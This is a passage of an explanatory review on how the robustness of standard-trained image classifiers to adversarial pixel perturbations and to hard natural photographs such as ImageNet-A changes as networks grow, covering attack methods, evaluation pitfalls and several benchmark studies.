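# Robustness of standard-trained image classifiers to worst-case perturbations as models grow

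## What is measured: small pixel changes and hard natural photographs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "minivan". Almost every current classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone can make such a network return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Networks have grown enormously since then, and the larger ones make far fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs and on some deliberately difficult ones. Growth has helped much less against small malicious changes, at least when networks were trained only on ordinary pictures.

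Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured a clean accuracy of 75.9% for ResNet-50 and 86.3% for Swin-L. ResNet-50 has 24 million parameters and is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Swin-L has 187 million parameters and is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. Swin-L was also pretrained on 14 million images before its parameters were adjusted on ImageNet's 1.28 million. "Scale" can mean parameters or training images, and this comparison changes both.

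Standard training works as follows. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a network with parameters $\theta$ computes one raw score per category, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training nudges the parameters, a small batch of images at a time, to lower the average loss:

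$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The training objective averages the loss over ordinary labelled images. It has no term for images that are very close to the training images but that no camera took.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network return $l$ for $x + r$, while keeping every pixel value in the legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss towards the wrong label. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, this turned correctly classified photographs into images that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the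 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They called the altered images adversarial examples and produced one for every image they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the effect.

In the 2013 paper, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size left none. The weakness was also not specific to one training run. Images computed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a separate network with layers of 100 units, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors in that network.

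A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an account of the cause and a much cheaper attack. Their argument was that a picture has so many pixels that tiny changes, all pushing the output the same way, add up to a large change, even in a purely linear model. An attacker with a cap $\epsilon$ on each pixel value should therefore move every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

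$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss changes with each pixel value, and computing it takes about as much work as computing the gradients for training. The fast gradient sign method uses it to shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, this changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, where people can still read digits after much larger changes, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

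### The budget, and accuracy in the worst case

The cap $\epsilon$, or perturbation budget, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value. This way of measuring a change is called the L-infinity norm. Some studies instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, the L2 norm, and figures under the two norms are not comparable. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a budget of 1/255 is one step, the smallest change the file can record. With 4/255 an attacker can move a value of 120 anywhere between 116 and 124, and with 8/255 anywhere between 112 and 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction. Each change is small, but the attacker can separately set all of the roughly 150,000 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

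*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, fixed the budget at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. These thresholds came from earlier work, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter a picture's true label. Studies of standard-trained networks often use smaller budgets, such as 0.001, which is about a quarter of the 1/255 step between adjacent pixel values. The attack feeds unrounded numbers straight into the network, so an ordinary image file could not hold the altered picture. Results at that budget are much more informative about how close a network's decision boundary lies to real photographs than about what a practical attacker could do.

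Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. For $N$ test images and a classifier $f$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is one for a correct label and zero for a wrong one. The minimum is taken inside the average, so each image contributes its worst case. If even one of the very many permitted changes $\delta$ produces a wrong label, the image counts as misclassified. The attacker may also change nothing, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

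Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers report robust accuracy as the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried, at a stated budget. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but a failed one may have missed a perturbation that works, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value for networks that were not trained for certification.

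### Projected gradient descent, and why a weak attack flatters a network

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

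The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget or the legal pixel range back inside. For example, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient always points upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays at 128, while other pixels may still be changing direction. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface where the one-step method overshoots.

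There was some reason to think this was enough. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how the conjecture fails in practice. One cause is the fixed step size, since results depend heavily on the value the experimenter picks. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the probability on the correct label approaches one. For a very confident network, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. They demonstrated this by dividing all the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by a constant, which changed none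 of its decisions but restored the vanished gradients. The same attack then gave a far more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct logit and its best rival by the gap between the first and third largest logits. Rescaling the logits cancels out, so a network's overconfidence no longer blinds the attack. This version aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
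- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the sequence on 49 networks from published defence papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. The largest gap between Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and the full sequence was on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where robust accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD alone and 0.00% under the full sequence. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

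Those networks had defences, some of which happened to disable gradients, but the same inflation occurs in networks without defences. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked Swin-S, a smaller relative of Swin-L, after standard training. At a budget of 0.001, its robust accuracy was 40.0% against 40 steps of PGD and 7.9% against AutoAttack. Two studies of the same network could therefore report robust accuracies that differ by a factor of about five because one used only PGD and the other used AutoAttack.

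### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the target network's own gradients, so it is a white-box attack, one in which the attacker has the complete model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on a different network and tries them on the target, relying on the carry-over reported in the 2013 paper. Mądry and colleagues measured both attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack, using seven steps of PGD at 8/255. The network's robust accuracy was 50.0% with its own gradients, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, so the last attack lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

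Transfer figures matter to anyone who keeps a model secret, but they are poor estimates of the worst case, because the gap between 50% and 86% comes from the attacker's choice of source network. Liu and colleagues found that altered images transfer less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either family, so a new architecture can look robust because the attack came from an old one. Transfer attacks are also useful as a check, since a transferred image that succeeds where the white-box attack failed is a sign that the white-box attack was broken.

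### Training against the attack, and filtering without one

The known way to raise robust accuracy substantially is adversarial training, which attacks the training images afresh at every step and fits the network to the results. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with their one-step method and cut a network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave it its present form:

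$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training adds only an inner maximum to the standard objective, and PGD approximates that maximum. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B, a network of 84 million parameters, on ImageNet, and it kept 57.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 83.4% for the same architecture after standard training. Each training step also takes several times as much computation because the attack has to run first.

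The other way to make hard inputs is adversarial filtering, in which researchers collect natural photographs and keep only those that a chosen model gets wrong, without altering any pixels. The best-known dataset made this way is ImageNet-A, which used ResNet-50 as the filtering model.

Scale affects the two kinds of difficulty very differently. Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on twenty networks, none trained on attacked images, at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The networks ranged from 2 million to 304 million parameters, and one had pretrained on 940 million images. Clean accuracy lay between 69.4% and 84.0%. Under attack, nineteen networks scored 0.0% and the twentieth 0.1%, or one of the thousand images tested. These scores depend on the budget as well as the network, since at a tenth of that budget the same networks scored from 6.1% to 59.8%. On ImageNet-A, Liu and colleagues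 measured accuracies of 0.1% for ResNet-50, 6.4% for the larger ResNet-152, and 61.0% for the pretrained Swin-L. The dataset's filtering more or less guarantees the ResNet-50 result.

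## Eighteen ImageNet networks attacked in 2018

Between 2012 and 2017, the error of the best ImageNet networks on clean images fell from 43.1% to 17.3%. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked whether this progress had reduced robustness. They attacked eighteen well-known networks from those years that had been trained for accuracy but not for resistance to attack.

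The networks belong to seven families, whose members share a design and differ mainly in depth or width. VGG networks stack many layers of small filters, and Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and DenseNets connect every layer in a block to all the others. MobileNets are small networks designed for phones. NASNet's building blocks came from an automated search.

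| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 | 56.9% |
| VGG 16 | 138 | 71.5% |
| VGG 19 | 144 | 71.1% |
| Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7 | 69.8% |
| Inception-v2 | 11.3 | 73.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 23.9 | 78.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 42.9 | 80.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 | 80.4% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 25.7 | 75.6% |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 44.8 | 77.0% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 60.6 | 77.8% |
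| DenseNet-121 | 8.2 | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.4 | 76.1% |
| DenseNet-161 (wider) | 29.0 | 77.6% |
| MobileNet-0.25-128 | 0.5 | 41.5% |
| MobileNet-0.50-160 | 1.4 | 59.1% |
| MobileNet-1.0-224 | 4.3 | 70.9% |
| NASNet | 88.9 | 82.7% |

### The attacks and the smallest distortion

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and, for each network, left out those it already misclassified. They then ran four white-box attacks:

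- The fast gradient sign method, with its single step.
- An iterative version, which splits the budget $\epsilon$ into $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$. It is PGD started from the original image, with steps too short to leave the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change under the L2 norm.
- EAD-L1, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the Carlini-Wagner objective.

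Most of the analysis rests on targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ at random and succeeds only if the network returns that label. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

$$\lambda\, f(x,t) + \|x - x_0\|_2^2, \qquad f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$. With $\kappa = 0$, the term $f$ stays positive until the target label has the highest logit, and after that only the size of the change matters. A larger $\kappa$ forces the target to win by a margin.

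Su and colleagues compared the networks by the smallest distortion that made an attack succeed on each image, rather than by robust accuracy at a fixed budget. They looked for this distortion with a binary search over $\epsilon$ for the iterative attack and over $\lambda$ for Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images for every network, so each network's average distortion includes almost every image. A higher average means that an attacker has to change the images more.

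Like measured robust accuracy, these distances are upper estimates. For a view from the other side, Su and colleagues computed the CLEVER score on 100 of the images. Suppose the correct label $c$ leads the target by some gap in logits, and that near the image this gap shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of change. The attacker then needs a change $\delta$ of at least

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{Z_c(x_0) - Z_t(x_0)}{L}$$

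CLEVER estimates $L$ by sampling gradients at random points around the image and extrapolating to the largest one with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The bound holds if $L$ is right, but CLEVER only estimates $L$. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) objected that the result is therefore not a true bound, and that a network with uninformative gradients would score too high. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method works on logits, which do not saturate, and samples widely enough that it probably escapes regions with uninformative gradients. The objection is less damaging for standard-trained networks, which are not designed to hide their gradients, than for defended ones.

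### Distortion against accuracy

The headline result is a fitted line. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest L-infinity distortion found by the iterative attack follows

$$\text{distortion} \approx \big(2.9\,\ln(1-\text{acc}) + 6.2\big)\times 10^{-2}$$

where $1-\text{acc}$ is the classification error. Halving the error subtracts $2.9 \times \ln 2 \approx 2.0$ hundredths, whatever the starting point. On this line AlexNet needs a change of about 0.038, or nearly 10/255, while NASNet needs about 0.011, or just under 3/255. Lines of the same form fitted the L2 distortions and the CLEVER scores. Su and colleagues concluded that better accuracy in general reduces robustness.

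That conclusion is stronger than the fit can support. The line runs through only six of the eighteen networks: AlexNet, the two VGGs, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. They make up the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and distortion. On any such frontier, a more accurate network has to be less robust, since otherwise it would beat a less accurate one on both measures. The downward slope therefore follows from how the six were chosen, and the informative parts are its steepness and the logarithmic shape. Some networks off the frontier do badly on both measures. MobileNet-0.50-160 was one of the most vulnerable of the eighteen, although only AlexNet and the smallest MobileNet had a lower accuracy on clean images than its 59.1%.

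Su and colleagues checked two other ways the pattern could be spurious. First, an accurate network's robustness is averaged over more images, including hard ones that may lie close to a decision boundary. They repeated the analysis on the 327 images that all eighteen networks classified correctly, and the trend held. Second, accurate networks might merely have been confusing near-synonyms, such as two breeds of dog. The pattern was the same when Su and colleagues attacked towards the label to which each network gave the lowest probability, which for 96.6% of images was far from the true label in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet's categories.

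Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) had earlier found the opposite in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, where more accurate networks needed larger changes to be fooled. They attacked eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG 16 and 19, GoogLeNet and three ResNets, on 10,000 training images that all eight classified correctly. On one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest pixel change was 1/255 for VGG 16 and 9/255 for ResNet-152. Their attacks computed one gradient and moved in that direction until the label changed, which overestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the loss surface curves. Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at each step. The difference in attacks is the most likely reason the results differ, though the two studies also used different images and different versions of some networks.

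### Size, depth and transfer

AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number of parameters, about 60 million, yet on the fitted line ResNet-152 tolerates a change of 0.018, less than half of AlexNet's 0.038. VGG 16 has more than twice as many parameters as either, and its tolerance falls between theirs. Su and colleagues found that networks in the same family had similar robustness despite large differences in size, and concluded that architecture matters more than size.

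In the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, successful attacks on deeper networks needed a larger L-infinity distortion. Su and colleagues call this improvement in robustness "slight" and give no figure for it. Among the three ResNets, it came with more than a doubling of parameters, from 25.7 to 60.6 million. Their accuracy also rose with depth, from 75.6% to 77.0% and 77.8%. Accuracy and robustness thus rose together within a family, which does not fit well with the claim that improving one reduces the other.

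The transfer tests covered all 306 ordered pairs of the eighteen networks, with altered images made on the first network and tested on the second. Most altered images fooled only members of the same family, but those made on VGG networks transferred well to all the other networks. With the untargeted iterative attack, transfer between different depths of VGG, ResNet or DenseNet was close to 100%. This suggests that adding layers to a design leaves much the same weaknesses in place. That test allowed changes of up to 0.3, or about 76/255, so it doesn't show how well smaller changes transfer.

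### Why smallest distortion and robust accuracy can disagree

Both measures come from the same underlying quantity. Let $d_i$ be the smallest distortion that fools a network on image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the network is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is then the share of images that need more than $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d_i > \epsilon\big]$$

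Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this function the robustness-perturbation curve. The average of the $d_i$ is the area under the whole curve, whereas robust accuracy at 4/255 is its height at one point. (Su and colleagues averaged only over correctly classified images, which divides the area by clean accuracy.)

Suppose two networks each classify the same ten images correctly. The first needs a change of just over 3/255 to be fooled on each image, while the second needs just over 1/255 on eight images and 9/255 on the other two. The average smallest distortion is about 3/255 for the first network and 2.6/255 for the second, so the first ranks higher on that measure. At a budget of 4/255, however, the first network's robust accuracy is 0% and the second's is 20%. At 2/255, the first network's is 100% and the second's is still 20%.

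The ranking of trained networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 62% at 1/255, against 57% for a network trained with a different robust loss, but at 4/255 it had 32% against 43%. The standard-trained network fell from 40% at 1/255 to 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues found that all ten defended ImageNet networks they tested moved at least two places in the ranking as the L-infinity budget varied.

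Once nearly every image can be misclassified within the perturbation budget, standard-trained networks all have robust accuracy near zero, so it cannot rank them. The smallest distortion needed to fool each network still can. For example, networks with average distortions of 3/255 and 10/255 may both have robust accuracy near zero at a budget of 16/255. Su and colleagues' measure, the smallest distortion, is therefore more sensitive, but their attacks had to produce a chosen label, so their distances overstate the distortion needed to cause a mistake of any kind.

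### Attack success at small budgets, and Inception at different widths

The best numbers from this period for accuracy at fixed small budgets come from an earlier paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked a standard-trained Inception v3, a design that Su and colleagues later included, on the 50,000 validation images. Its clean accuracy was about 78%, and the table gives its accuracy under three attacks.

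| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At 4/255 the best of these attacks already left only one image in eighteen correctly classified. The attacks in the other two rows were weak. The one-step attack did slightly worse at 16/255 than at 8/255, although a larger budget can only help an attacker who searches well. Repeated steps away from the correct label should be at least as effective as steps towards a particular wrong one, because any wrong label counts. They left 25.9% of images correctly classified at 16/255, even though the table shows that at most 0.7% were robust. The probable cause is the vanishing cross-entropy gradient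 that Croce and Hein later described.

The iterative attacks moved each pixel by 1/255 per step, for two or three steps at the smallest budget and 20 at the largest. Twenty steps take about 40 forward and backward passes in total. AutoAttack takes up to 7,566, according to Scionis and colleagues.

Kurakin and colleagues used these three attacks to test the effect of size more cleanly than a comparison of different architectures could. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and kept everything else the same. Parameters grow roughly with the square of that factor, so the widest network had about sixteen times as many as the narrowest. At each width they trained one network on ordinary images and one on a mixture that included attacked images. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean images.

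Clean accuracy kept rising with width, by less and less. For the standard-trained networks the robustness ratio peaked at an intermediate width and was lower for both smaller and larger networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the largest networks may have begun to overfit. (With adversarial training, the ratio generally kept growing with width.)

The peak is weak evidence for a best size. Because clean accuracy rises with width, the ratio can fall while accuracy under attack stays level. There was only one standard-trained network per width, so normal variation between training runs could move the peak. And where an attack fails on a quarter of the images, the curve may show how often the attack failed at each width instead of how robust the networks were. Kurakin and colleagues also compared the ordinary Inception v3 with a deeper version that had two extra blocks. Against the one-step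 attack at 4/255, the deeper network scored 30.0% and the ordinary one 27.2%, a small gain in the same direction as the effect Su and colleagues reported.

### The conclusion that later work revised, and the one it kept

Under standard training, higher accuracy does not always come with lower robustness. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued that Su and colleagues could not isolate the effect of accuracy because they compared networks with different architectures and training recipes. They instead kept a small convolutional network fixed and varied only the number of training images, from 250 to 40,000, on synthetic letters, handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. More data lowered the test error, while the success rate of a 40-step attack at a budget of 0.3 barely changed. A budget that large could hide a difference if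 the attack succeeded on almost every image. On photographs of faces, they also measured the average size of the successful perturbations, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion. The experiment shows that a network can gain accuracy without losing robustness, but because it used small networks and small pictures, it does not settle whether the same holds among the ImageNet designs.

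*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with standard-trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that adversarial training, in which networks train on attacked images, still substantially reduced clean accuracy. Whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy is disputed in theory. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss may be unavoidable, while *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is not inherent.

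The finding that increasing a network's size does little to improve its robustness has held up much better. It agrees with Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results at a perturbation budget of 0.01, where even networks twice the size of VGG 19 scored close to zero.

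## ImageNet-A and its rising scores

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a fixed test set of 7,500 web photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Scores on it have since risen from about 2% to more than 70%. Larger models brought no similar rise in the near-zero scores that Shao and colleagues measured under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.01.

### Choosing the photographs

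Hendrycks and colleagues first cut ImageNet's 1,000 categories to 200, so that any confusion among them would be a serious error. Mixing up a Norwich terrier and a Norfolk terrier is forgivable, whereas taking a Persian cat for a candle is not. They dropped rare categories such as "snow leopard", categories whose appearance has changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", and things that usually form the backdrop, such as "valley". Then they worked in five steps:

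1. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where users label pictures of animals, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small, since for some categories no image would have survived the filter.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on every photograph. One had extra training on the 200 categories alone, and the other was an ordinary 1,000-category network of which they read only the 200 relevant outputs. Each network classified ten crops: the centre, the four corners, and the mirror image of each. One correct answer on any crop removed the photograph.
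3. They also removed a photograph if either network gave the correct label a probability above 15%. This got rid of near misses.
4. They allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat mistaken for lynx, at most 15 times in the shortlist.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the categories picked the final images by hand. They looked for clear pictures that showed only one of the categories, and the work took several months.

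For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, or 11%. The cap on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, which implies that the network had given dragonflies at least 97 different wrong labels. The students kept 80, about one in a thousand of the downloaded photographs, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

The last step, hand selection, matters because the filter collects mislabeled pictures as well as hard ones. If a user has tagged a picture "dragonfly" and no dragonfly is visible in it, even a good classifier will fail on it, so the picture will easily pass the first four steps. Hand selection removes such pictures, but it also means the students' taste shaped the set.

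Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The students had memorised the categories and picked the images for clarity, so an untrained person would probably score lower. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on the standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. ImageNet-A also differs statistically from standard ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two sets of images using the features an Inception network computes for them, and it is zero for identical distributions. It is 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between the validation set and ImageNet-A.

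Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidates and described some recurring errors. Networks label thin radiating lines as harvestmen, which are long-legged arachnids. They also associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, so the background can determine the predicted label. Across frames of one swimming alligator, the prediction changed between unrelated categories, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

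### The first scores, and the later ones

The team trained a new ResNet-50, which scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, where random guessing among 200 labels would score 0.5%. Liu and colleagues measured 0.1% for ResNet-50, likely because they tested the widely distributed copy, which was probably used for some of the filtering. A newly trained network makes slightly different mistakes.

Other convolutional networks of the time did about as badly, with accuracies of 1.77% for AlexNet, 2.63% for VGG 16 and 2.16% for DenseNet-121. Networks from every family tested thus misclassified most of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with pixel attacks, which Su and colleagues had found to transfer mostly within a family of networks.

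Methods for making networks more robust hardly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. Several change the training images, for example by pasting part of one picture into another or blending two pictures and their labels. The best of these, CutMix, reached 7.3%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly below the standard-trained one. After fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A, the standard ResNet-50 still scored below 2% on the other 20%.

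Larger and newer networks scored higher. ResNet-152 reached 6.1%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million labelled images, raised its score to 11.41%. DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which were heavily altered during training, scored 19.0% in its small version and 28.2% in its base version. In 2023, *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues) reported 71.28% for CLIP ViT-L/14, a large transformer that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP dates from 2021, so 71% is only a lower bound on what the best classifiers of 2026 can do.

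Few of these comparisons isolate one kind of scale. The table sorts them by what changed between the two networks.

| What changed | Networks | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 2.2% to 6.1% |
| Parameters | Res2Net-50 to Res2Net-152 | 14.6% to 22.4% |
| Parameters | DeiT-small to DeiT-base | 19.0% to 28.2% |
| Training images | ResNet-50, without and with ImageNet-21K | 2.2% to 11.4% |
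| Training images | ResNeXt-101, without and with a billion Instagram images | 10.2% to 45.4% |
| Design, at the same depth | ResNet-50 to Res2Net-50 | 2.2% to 14.6% |
| Parameters, images and design | ResNet-50 to pretrained Swin-L | 0.1% to 61.0% |
| Parameters, images, design and training method | ResNet-50 to CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.2% to 71.3% |

Adding parameters or training images helps even when the other stays fixed. The largest gains come from comparisons that change several things at once, so they don't show how much of the gain is due to model size. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were more promising than more data, because ten times as many training images had raised a ResNet-50's score by only 9.2 percentage points, while the redesigned blocks of Res2Net, which process features at several scales within a layer, had added 12.4. The Instagram result suggests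 that conclusion was premature.

### Gains on one hard set that do not carry over to another

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested whether the same remedies work across several kinds of difficult images. Their main new test set was ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Unlike those in ImageNet-A, its images were not chosen because a network misclassified them. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 and variants that each differ from it in one respect. AugMix and DeepAugment distort the training images.

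| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 77.6% | 11.4% | 37.2% |
| With AugMix | 77.5% | 3.8% | 41.1% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 3.9% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 6.1% | 41.3% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 53.8% | 1.7% | 31.4% |

Extra training images raised the ImageNet-A score fivefold but left ImageNet-R almost unchanged. Distorted training images raised the ImageNet-R score but had little effect on ImageNet-A. Only the larger network improved on both, and only modestly. On a third test, which used photographs of shop fronts, the error rate roughly doubled when networks trained on North American pictures were tested on French ones, and none of the methods tried there helped much.

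The pretrained ResNet-50 and the AugMix one have nearly the same clean accuracy (77.6% and 77.5%), but the pretrained one scores three times as high on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152 has a higher clean accuracy than the pretrained ResNet-50 but about half its ImageNet-A score. More varied training images therefore improve ImageNet-A scores in a way that clean accuracy does not reflect.

### Varying images, training length and size separately

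The cleanest experiment on scale and naturally difficult images is in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020). They pretrained two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on sets of 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images from ImageNet-21K. For each set size they used five training lengths, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million steps, and then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet in the same way.

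Controlling training length separately matters because a larger dataset usually comes with more computation. At the longest setting, a network trains for the same number of steps whether it sees each of 1.28 million images about 900 times or each of 13 million images about 90 times, so any difference in results comes from the variety of the images.

Djolonga and colleagues reported relative reductions in error. If $e_0$ is the error of the baseline network and $e_1$ that of the scaled one, the reduction is

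$$\frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0}$$

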